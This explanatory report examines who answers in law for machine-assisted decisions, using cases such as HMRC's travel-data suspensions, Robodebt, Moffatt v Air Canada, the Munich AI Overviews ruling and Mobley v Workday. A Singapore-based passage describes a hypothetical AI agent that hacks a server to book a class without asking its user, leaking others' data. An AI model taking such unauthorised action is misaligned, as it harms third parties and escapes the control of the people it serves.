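# Human legal responsibility for machine-assisted decisions, and the powers to stop, correct and repair that it requires

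## What machine-assisted decisions are and what it means to answer for them

In a machine-assisted decision, software does some or all of the work of deciding something about a person, such as whether to pay them a benefit, grant them a loan or offer them a job. An automated service routinely uses software to prepare, recommend, make or carry out such decisions. Software has no legal standing, so when a decision turns out wrong, courts, regulators and employers look for a person or an organisation to answer for it. Answering for a decision means explaining what happened, bearing the legal consequences and, usually, putting the matter right.

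Simon Pilbrow, a father of two, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from Heathrow and back. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, later wrote to tell him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments. The Detail reports his case in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had matched Child Benefit records against airline data and given HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have spent more than 12 weeks abroad. HMRC staff then suspended the payments and asked for proof of residence. The airline data included people who had booked flights but never taken them, so a family that cancelled a trip could appear to have emigrated.

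According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, staff had suspended 23,794 claims in this way by October 2025. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of them as eligible. That figure may somewhat overstate the eligible share, because HMRC had by then begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents.

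HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, since a member of staff made each suspension by hand. That suggests the clerk should answer to Mr Pilbrow, but a clerk in September 2025 probably had no practical way to discover that a flagged parent still worked in Britain. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job there, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The clerk was left with a match, some guidance and a few simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died.

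Responsibility might also lie with people who acted earlier. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. The Home Office supplied the matches, though it had advised that the data alone could not establish residence. The pilot looked back 12 months but the rollout looked back five years, a change HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A holiday in 2023 would probably never have been picked up under the pilot's rules. HMRC had not appointed a single senior official to be responsible for the whole programme.

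### Software that informs, recommends, decides or acts

How much a clerk can do depends on the software's role in the work. Software informs when it shows a person facts, such as payroll records, and the person works out the answer. It recommends when it proposes an answer for a person to accept or reject. The travel match began as information (the Home Office called it a starting point for further enquiries), but once suspension became the standard next step, a match amounted to a recommendation to suspend.

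Software makes a decision if its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began annual checks in which clients must confirm their circumstances by a deadline or have their payments suspended. Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days* describes the suspensions as automatic. Some people who had sent in their forms on time were suspended because staff had not yet processed the forms.

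Software acts when it also carries out what follows from a decision, over several steps. The current form is the AI agent, an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks with little supervision. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, describes agents that compare options, apply an organisation's internal rules, instruct other systems and execute transactions. They particularly worry that one agent will make a mistake, the agent it hands work to will treat that mistake as fact, and an irreversible step will follow before any human has looked at the whole chain.

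In practice, software can move from one of these kinds to another, and it tends to move towards less human involvement. One reason is that caseloads grow. HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August 2025 and 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. Checks that need judgement are slow and require experienced people, so they are the obvious thing to drop when numbers rise or staff are short. Past success can also lead an organisation to drop these checks. In the pilot, 61% of the enquiries ended in a finding that the claimant was ineligible, and HMRC took this as support for suspending payments at once. But experienced staff had filtered the matches first in the pilot, and HMRC then removed that filter while keeping the immediate suspensions.

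The role people are given also affects how they perform it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort arrangements by what the human contributes to the result. With a route planner, for example, a driver may accept or refuse a single route, choose from several at the end, or shape the journey from the start. They argue that a person who can only say "proceed" or "halt" is especially prone to fatigue, to lacking the courage or perceived authority to halt anything, and to automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Their argument is theoretical, based on a formal model and earlier literature, and they do not measure how often such failures occur. A separate test determines whether such a limited role legally counts as human involvement at all.

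### Forms of legal responsibility

"Responsible" has at least two senses. Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies*, a draft for the Council of Europe, distinguishes historic responsibility, which allocates the consequences of something that has happened, from prospective responsibility, the duties that come with a role and aim to prevent harm. A clerk's manager has prospective responsibility every working day. Historic responsibility takes several legal forms, which have quite different effects for the person who lost the money.

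**Compensation** is payment for harm. What the victim has to prove varies by legal system and by kind of harm. Some rules require intention or other blameworthy conduct. Negligence rules require a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. Yeung argues that none of these rules is self-evidently correct, since each strikes a different balance between the freedom of those who act and the security of those they may injure. Human rights violations are a special case because responsibility for them is strict, with no need to prove fault.

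Compensation differs from arrears because it covers the harm caused by not being paid on time. The New Zealand ministry paid its clients what it should have paid them earlier, but as Waatea News points out, the country's Social Security Act provides no compensation for the overdue bills or the borrowing in between. HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. The small sum may equally reflect the need for claimants to come forward and make a case.

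**Annulment** means that a court or tribunal sets aside or replaces an official decision, for example because the official misread the law or ignored relevant evidence. The claimant need not show that anybody was careless. For Child Benefit in Britain, the claimant first asks HMRC to look at its decision again, which is called a Mandatory Reconsideration, and can then appeal. Annulment is often what a claimant wants most, since it restores the weekly payment. But it normally affects only one decision, so the neighbour with the same false travel record has to bring a separate challenge unless the office acts on its own initiative.

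**Regulatory fines** punish an organisation for how it runs a service, whether or not anyone sues. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The money goes to the state. Each member country decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all, so the threat can be much weaker for a benefits agency than for a bank.

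**Professional discipline** and **criminal liability** apply to named individuals, and Australia's Robodebt affair shows how much the two differ. Robodebt was an unlawful automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. A royal commission reported on it in 2023. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* lists the bodies that the commission, in a sealed final chapter, asked to investigate individuals: the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a leading legal body, heads of departments and the agency that governs the public service. Each could act only within its own powers. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that by mid-2024 the Public Service Commissioner had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations. Sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion.

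The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. One reason, according to its statement printed in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, was that it could make findings but could not punish anyone or give victims a remedy. It later did investigate, taking evidence from more than 40 witnesses. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Monthly update March 2026* (2026) reports its conclusion that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as its statute defines it.

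Such a finding is not a conviction, and the commission ruled out referring the two for criminal charges. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that criminal cases are harder to build partly because anti-corruption commissions can compel people to give evidence, but prosecutors cannot then use that evidence against them. The welfare agency had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

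### The organisation and the individual

Compensation, annulment and fines mostly concern the organisation. An employer generally pays for its staff's carelessness at work, and a claimant can have a decision annulled without knowing who made it. Discipline concerns individuals, and so does most criminal liability, though many countries can also convict companies. An organisation may therefore be fully liable while no individual is. This happens easily with software because many people each contribute a little, which Yeung calls the problem of "many hands". The workshop of May 2025 is an example. HMRC told the auditors that staff had felt empowered to make the change at a working level, and nobody there had the job of considering how it would affect eligible families.

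The opposite mistake is to hold the nearest human responsible for everything. Chiodo and colleagues adopt Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision, while the faulty system stays in use. Blaming the clerk who suspended Mr Pilbrow's payments would come close to this.

Naming somebody more senior helps only if that person can find out what is happening and do something about it. Artzt and deVadoss argue that oversight is meaningful only where the responsible party has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs. At New Zealand's ministry, different people had these. The ministry's new checks wrongly cut off the Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement, for 16,270 pensioners. A staff member queried the suspensions on 30 April 2026, two days after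 the payments began, but senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August. *Another bungle over benefits*, in the Otago Daily Times, reproduces an exchange in which the Prime Minister told Parliament he was confident that automated decision-making and the new reviews had not led to wrongful cancellations of main benefits. But the ministry later counted 2,460 main-benefit clients whose payments it had suspended because of its own backlog.

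### The parties and the three powers

This report uses four terms for the parties. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work; an agency that builds its own software is both. The responsible person is the named human who must answer, inside the organisation or in law, for how an automated service works. A reviewer checks a machine's recommendation before or after it takes effect. Reviewers answer for their own checking, which is a much narrower responsibility than answering for the service.

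A responsible person needs three powers.

- **Stop** means halting all or part of an automated service while it is running. At the end of October 2025 HMRC stopped opening new enquiries based on travel data. This protected families whom it had not yet flagged, but payments already suspended stayed suspended until staff dealt with them.
- **Correction** means changing one wrong decision and its effects. Tom Evison, aged 84, handed in his documents at a New Zealand service centre a week before the deadline and lost his Disability Allowance anyway. In Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up* the ministry confirms that he had filed on time and that it paid him back the following week. That did nothing for other clients whose forms sat in the same backlog.
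- **Repair** means removing a fault, then finding and undoing its effects in every case it touched. HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, ran it over all the open enquiries and by the middle of November had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments.

### An invented benefits office

Real agencies seldom have the figures that would show how these powers work together. HMRC could not give the auditors an average time for reinstating a payment. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development had to go through 51,000 client files one by one to learn how many people its backlog had affected (*Findings of review into suspension of some payments*, 2026). The example below therefore uses an invented benefits office and invented figures.

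| Invented benefits office | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Claims the software processes | 10,000 a week |
| Recommendations to refuse or reduce a benefit | 1,500 a week |
| Reviewers' working time, all reviewers together | 500 hours a week |
| Time for a full review of one case | 15 minutes |
| Wrong decisions in normal running | 100 a week |
| Wrong decisions after a faulty software update | 300 a week |

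For simplicity, all the wrong decisions here are refusals or reductions, so each one leaves a claimant with less money than the law provides. Real offices also pay people who are not entitled. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million of Child Benefit through fraud and error in 2024-25.

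## Working out who answers in law

Several organisations have argued in court that they should not have to answer for a wrong statement or decision because it came from their software. Judges have mostly rejected this argument. Their reasons draw on the forms of responsibility described above, all of which depend on a party who can do things that software cannot.

Software owns nothing, so an award of compensation against it would be worthless to the winner. It also has nothing to lose, so penalties cannot deter it. When a Munich court ordered Google in May 2026 to stop repeating false claims about two publishers, the penalties it threatened were ones that only a company and its people could suffer: fines of up to €250,000 per violation, or detention for members of Google's management. Software also holds no office, whereas statutes usually give an office-holder the power to grant or refuse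 a benefit, and a tribunal that annuls a refusal is setting aside that person's decision. Finally, negligence depends on whether someone took the care they owed to another, and only people, or organisations made up of people, can understand a duty and change what they do to meet it.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that a company has to answer for the mistakes of the human writers, lawyers and doctors it employs. If it could disown the same mistakes when an AI system made them, it would have an extra incentive to replace those people with AI.

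These reasons describe current law. A legislature could change some of them, since a company is not human either, yet it owns property, pays fines and owes duties.

### The responsibility gap and electronic personality

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for an event only if they knew enough about what was happening and could have acted differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and the operator undertakes to use it within that specification, so after an accident one can usually find out which of them was at fault. But a learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither has the control that responsibility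 requires. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The argument is strongest when it concerns blame. If nobody could have foreseen what a system would do, it seems unfair to blame anybody, and most serious crimes and disciplinary charges require some fault. The argument is much weaker for compensation and annulment, which the law often imposes on people who had no control over the particular event. An employer pays for the harm its staff carelessly cause even if it told them to be careful, and in many countries the keeper of an animal pays for the harm the animal does. A tribunal can annul a benefit decision that nobody could have known was wrong at the time.

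Another reply is that somebody controlled the decision to put an unpredictable system into a job where its mistakes would hurt people. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, similarly argues that if software cannot bear responsibility, then responsibility stays with those who designed the system, set its thresholds, supplied its data, bought it and benefited from it. This seems right, but they may be a dozen organisations, and the argument does not establish how to divide responsibility among them. Few of the failures in this report involve Matthias's problem at all. HMRC's travel match and the Robodebt calculation were simple and predictable, and people could have found the errors by checking.

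In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. The practical appeal of electronic personhood is that a victim who cannot tell whether the programmer, the seller or the user was at fault would at least know whom to sue.

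More than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the proposal overrated what robots could do, and they rejected the comparison with companies because companies are directed by people. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability.

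An electronic person has only the assets that somebody gives it. Suppose the invented benefits office's software were one, with £100,000 in its account, and each wrong decision caused £100 of loss. The service makes 300 wrong decisions a week after the faulty update, so compensation of £30,000 a week would empty the account during the fourth week. Later claimants would have nobody to collect from, because the office that installed the update would be shielded and owe nothing. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but a law can require the office to insure itself without making its software a legal person. In a 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

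Courts decide which people or organisations are liable by asking whose decision or statement it was, who owed the injured person a duty, who controlled the system, and who can pay or put the matter right. The answers may identify different parties, and more than one can be liable at once.

### Whose decision or statement was it?

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google's generative AI places above the links. The summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for telephone calls that never took place and frequent name changes. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

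Google argued that the overview was a form of search result. Under German case law, a search engine operator is responsible for the content of other people's pages only after somebody has alerted it to an obvious violation. In a judgment of 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held instead that the overview was Google's own statement. Google's system had put the answer in its own words and order and, more importantly, had included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court added that if Google were not responsible for those claims, nobody would be, since the publisher could not have sued the owners of pages that had never made them.

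Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared these users with people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a statement makes sense on its own, the publisher is liable for it even if a diligent reader could have found it to be false. The court also observed that an overview would be of little use if users had to verify it link by link.

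The publisher did not have to show that Google had been careless. According to the official German text, published as LG München I (2026), an order to stop an interference of this kind does not depend on fault. The remedy was limited accordingly, and the court ordered Google to stop but awarded no damages. The publisher and its subsidiary also did not win on everything. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court refused to ban an allegation about a debt-collection agency because it did not think the allegation damaging enough to make Google prove it true.

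The Munich judgment is an interim ruling from a regional court. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that it was not yet final and that Google would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, compares it with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and sees the courts reaching the same result under different statutes. That may overstate their agreement. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the summary at issue was not false. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich judgment and one other German decision take different approaches, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes an emerging debate. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter.

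Public authorities face a further difficulty because the law may require a particular official to make a decision. If a program does the work and no official considers the case, it is not obvious that anyone has made a decision. An Australian appeal court took roughly this view of a computer-generated tax letter in *Pintarich* (2018). Australia's legislature had already dealt with the problem for social security through a deeming clause, which treats a computer's decision as that of a named office-holder.

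Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, quote in full section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section allows the Secretary, the official in charge of the department, to arrange for the use of computer programs "under the Secretary's control" for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision that a program makes under such an arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

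This helps a claimant, who can challenge the refusal as the Secretary's decision without working out who wrote the program or how it reached the result. But the clause settles only who made the decision, and a court may still find the decision unlawful. The Robodebt scheme assumed that people had earned their annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. Deanna Amato challenged a debt calculated this way, and in November 2019 the government agreed to a court order that its demand for payment was not valid. According to Lloyd and Musgrove's summary of the order in *Automated decision-making and administrative law* (2021), the information could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed anything. A human official could not lawfully have raised a debt on that basis either.

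Much depends on the words "under the Secretary's control", but the section sets no test for them. Parliament added the clause in 2001 as a small part of a bill on debt recovery. The explanation it received described a program that would deduct existing debts from people's payments, a task that involves little judgement. But the clause covers every kind of decision, including those that call for discretion. Three years later the Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body, recommended that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved. Jobberns and Guihot found 35 Australian federal statutes that let computers decide for an office-holder, most of them passed with little or no debate about the risks. The law can therefore treat thousands of decisions a week as a Secretary's own, even if no statute ensures that she can see or stop them.

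### Who owed the duty?

A claimant who seeks compensation must often show more than whose statement it was. If they allege negligence, they must also show that the other party owed them a duty of care.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website the same day, and the site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

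Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since nothing on the site suggested that one part of it was more trustworthy than another, and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute for the full fare. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, which covered the loss of $650.88 plus interest and fees.

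Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member wrote that this amounted to suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and many accounts of the case report that description as the airline's own claim. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

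The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also put in very little evidence. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. So the tribunal never had to decide how much testing or monitoring would have counted as reasonable care, a question that a company with a better-prepared defence would want to argue.

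Some duties come with a profession rather than a sale, and these can make an individual answerable for a machine's output. Lawyers, for example, have a duty not to mislead the court. In June 2025 the Divisional Court in London considered two cases together, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited were invented. The client had done the research himself with AI tools and accepted the blame, but the court still referred his solicitor to the professional regulator for submitting the citations to a court without checking them.

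The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using generative AI, and the court did not need to decide whether she had. It reasoned that either she had knowingly cited false cases or she had used AI and was not telling the truth about it, and that both would be serious. It referred her to her regulator. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The court could have started contempt proceedings but chose not to, and it stressed that this decision was not a precedent. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, so that responsibility would not rest only on the junior lawyer who drafted the document.

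This kind of professional duty works well when the person who signs can check the work. Any lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes. HMRC's temporary staff could not check the travel matches so easily, so disciplining them on the same principle would be much harder to justify.

### Who controlled the system?

When an organisation buys its software, the provider and the deployer can each claim that the other was in charge. This question was easy for the Munich court because Google had both built the system and offered it to the public. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared each overview with its source pages. But HMRC and the Home Office each controlled part of the Child Benefit checks.

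*Mobley v Workday* will test the question between private companies. Workday supplies software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it, was rejected each time, and in 2023 sued Workday instead of the employers. He and other applicants allege that the screening discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday answers that its software only evaluates qualifications and that the employer decides. Montgomery describes this appeal to a human decision-maker as the inverse of Air Canada's argument, which put responsibility on the airline's software.

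The judge, Rita Lin, has let much of the case go forward. In 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed part of the traditional job of choosing among applicants over to its tools. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In March 2026, HR Dive reports, Judge Lin ruled that applicants could bring age claims for disparate impact. Such a claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more, and the claimant does not have to prove intent. That suits cases about software, which has no intentions. The judge later refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

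Her ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt more directly with control. Workday had asked her to dismiss the claims under California's employment discrimination statute, arguing that they lacked a sufficient connection with the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she let those claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive notes that Workday had not challenged that allegation. The law of a provider's home state may therefore apply to tools it runs from there, wherever the employer is.

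In the same ruling, the judge revived one applicant's claim that the tools had screened her out because of asthma and a history of cancer. She now alleges that they did so indirectly, through medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. But the judge threw out the plaintiffs' racial discrimination claim and the claims that treated Workday as a direct employer, as Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026) reports.

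On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so these rulings are not findings against Workday. Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminated against anyone, or how far employers left the choice to them. Proof may be difficult, because in May 2026 another judge in the case held that the applicants could not have Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that lawyer-client privilege covered the data because Workday's attorneys had curated it and used the results. So the party with the most control over a system may also hold the best evidence about it, and be entitled to withhold some of that evidence.

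If the agency theory succeeds, the provider of a screening tool could be held liable as well as the employers that use it. As Montgomery points out, an employer is still responsible for a discriminatory outcome whether it built the tool or bought it.

### Who can pay or put it right?

The party that can pay is sometimes unable to fix the fault. An employer can compensate a rejected applicant or reconsider the application, but it probably cannot retrain Workday's model. Google could both pay and correct its own system, but the Munich case shows why a court may still have to give an order. When the publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but eight days later a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more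 information. Google eventually told the court that a machine-learning revision had removed the text, but the court granted the injunction anyway because nobody could reliably rule out that the system would generate the claims again.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to get money from whoever made the software. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the rules of 1985. Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in it causes certain kinds of harm. Three of the changes bear on problems already described:

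- In judging whether a product is defective, a court must take into account its ability to go on learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from its own later updates, or from its failure to supply an update that safety required. This goes some way towards closing Matthias's gap, at least for compensation.
- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
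- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

However, the directive will do little for most of the people in this report. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they did not use for professional purposes. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or breach of privacy alone. A patient injured by diagnostic software can therefore claim under the directive, but a family that loses its Child Benefit or an applicant rejected by a screening tool generally cannot.

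A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of those people. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims therefore still depend on national rules of proof, which differ from country to country. A rejected applicant may have to show how a system reached its result without any special right to obtain evidence about it.

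The EU's AI Act does not fill that gap. The Munich court noted that the parts of the Act already in force offered an injured party only a complaint to the market surveillance authority, in addition to whatever national law provides. In June 2026, Montgomery reports, the European Parliament voted to postpone the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, until December 2027.

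### Several parties and an AI agent

An AI agent makes all four questions harder to answer because it can work across several companies' systems in a single task. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that even a simple agent may have two providers under EU law, each with different obligations. One supplies the general-purpose model and the other builds the agent on it.

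Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asked a group of lawyers and technologists to study the problem, and they produced a discussion paper in May 2026. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, by a senior executive at the government's technology agency, illustrates the difficulties with an example. A user tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it, and other people's personal information leaks. The agent's reasoning log shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it judged that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

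The people whose data leaked will struggle to bring an ordinary negligence claim. The company that built the model did not know of them, so it is doubtful whether it owed them a duty. They need only show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but that is hard when the task was booking a class and the result was a cyberattack. The cause might lie in the user's instruction, the deployer's safety rules or the model's training, and an outsider could tell which only with logs and code that belong to other people.

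Existing case law offers limited help. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, a glitch led a trading program to carry out cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked to what its programmer had intended. That approach was sensible for a program that did exactly what its instructions required, but it is harder to apply to an agent that can take steps no programmer had in mind.

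One option would be strict liability for certain parties. A company would then pay only when its agent does harm, so if testing prevents harm, a company that tests carefully would pay less often. This weakens the article's objection that companies would lose their incentive to test because those that tested thoroughly would carry the same exposure as those that did not. Strict liability would not determine whether the model's provider, the agent's provider or the deployer should be liable, and the article treats that question as unsettled. Schneier would place the responsibility on whoever deploys the agent, as though the agent were an employee. This would give victims a single defendant who is fairly easy to find, and that defendant could then pursue its suppliers.

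### When the organisation is the victim

An organisation that automates a process may also need to show that someone there, or something in the design of the process, took account of what the organisation was told. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, failed to show this in the English courts in *SKAT v Solo Capital*, which the law firm Dechert summarises in *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026). Between 2012 and 2015 SKAT paid 4,170 claims for refunds of tax on dividends, worth about £1.4 billion. The traders had sold shares just before a dividend and delivered them just after it. This obscured who had owned the shares at the time, so more than one party could claim back tax that had been paid only once.

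SKAT sued for fraudulent misrepresentation. In English law, a claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement dishonestly and that the claimant relied on it. The claimant's own carelessness does not usually defeat the claim, but the statement must have had some effect. The employee who processed the refunds did not need to analyse what the forms asserted, so the court found that no human had relied on those assertions.

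English law also accepts that a computer process relies on a statement if its designers built it on the assumption that whoever supplied the information would be telling the truth. SKAT produced no evidence that it had designed its process that way. Its system paid any claim that arrived in the correct form. The court considered SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that their weakness had caused the payments. It dismissed SKAT's claim in 2025.

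The result is uncomfortable, because the less an authority checks, the harder it is to prove that anyone deceived it. The same defence may not work against every automated office. Many benefits agencies can recover overpayments by statute without proving deceit, and an authority with a documented rule about which statement each payment depends on would be in a stronger position than SKAT. SKAT obtained permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in March 2027.

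## Checking whether the human part in a decision is real

A person can handle a case without deciding anything about it, as the SKAT employee who processed the refund claims did. Under data protection law in Europe and Britain, an organisation has extra duties if no human takes a real part in an important decision, and in some cases it is not allowed to make the decision. So organisations have an incentive to put a person at the end of the process and call the result a human decision.

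### The European rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision it covers. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can also give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

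Uber's system for suspending drivers is a simple example, at least as the Dutch data protection authority describes it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the system automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the authority fined Uber for making these decisions without human involvement and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber has appealed. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that the company says people now take part in such decisions.

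Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and most disputed services have a person somewhere in the process. If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, an office could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines of 2017. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review".

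In *SCHUFA*, the people who might have exercised judgement worked for a different company from the one that ran the software. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

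The EU's Court of Justice rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU court held that a score with such a "determining role" was itself a decision that significantly affected OQ. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal to her properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects.

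Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. The court set no percentage and did not examine how a bank employee reads a file. If a bank's staff looked at payslips and approved a third of the low scorers, the answer might well be different. Organisations therefore need to record how often people depart from the software's output, because that rate is important evidence. This also applies to HMRC's travel matches. British courts do not have to follow an EU judgment from 2023, but a claimant could still argue that a match which nearly always led to suspension was itself the decision.

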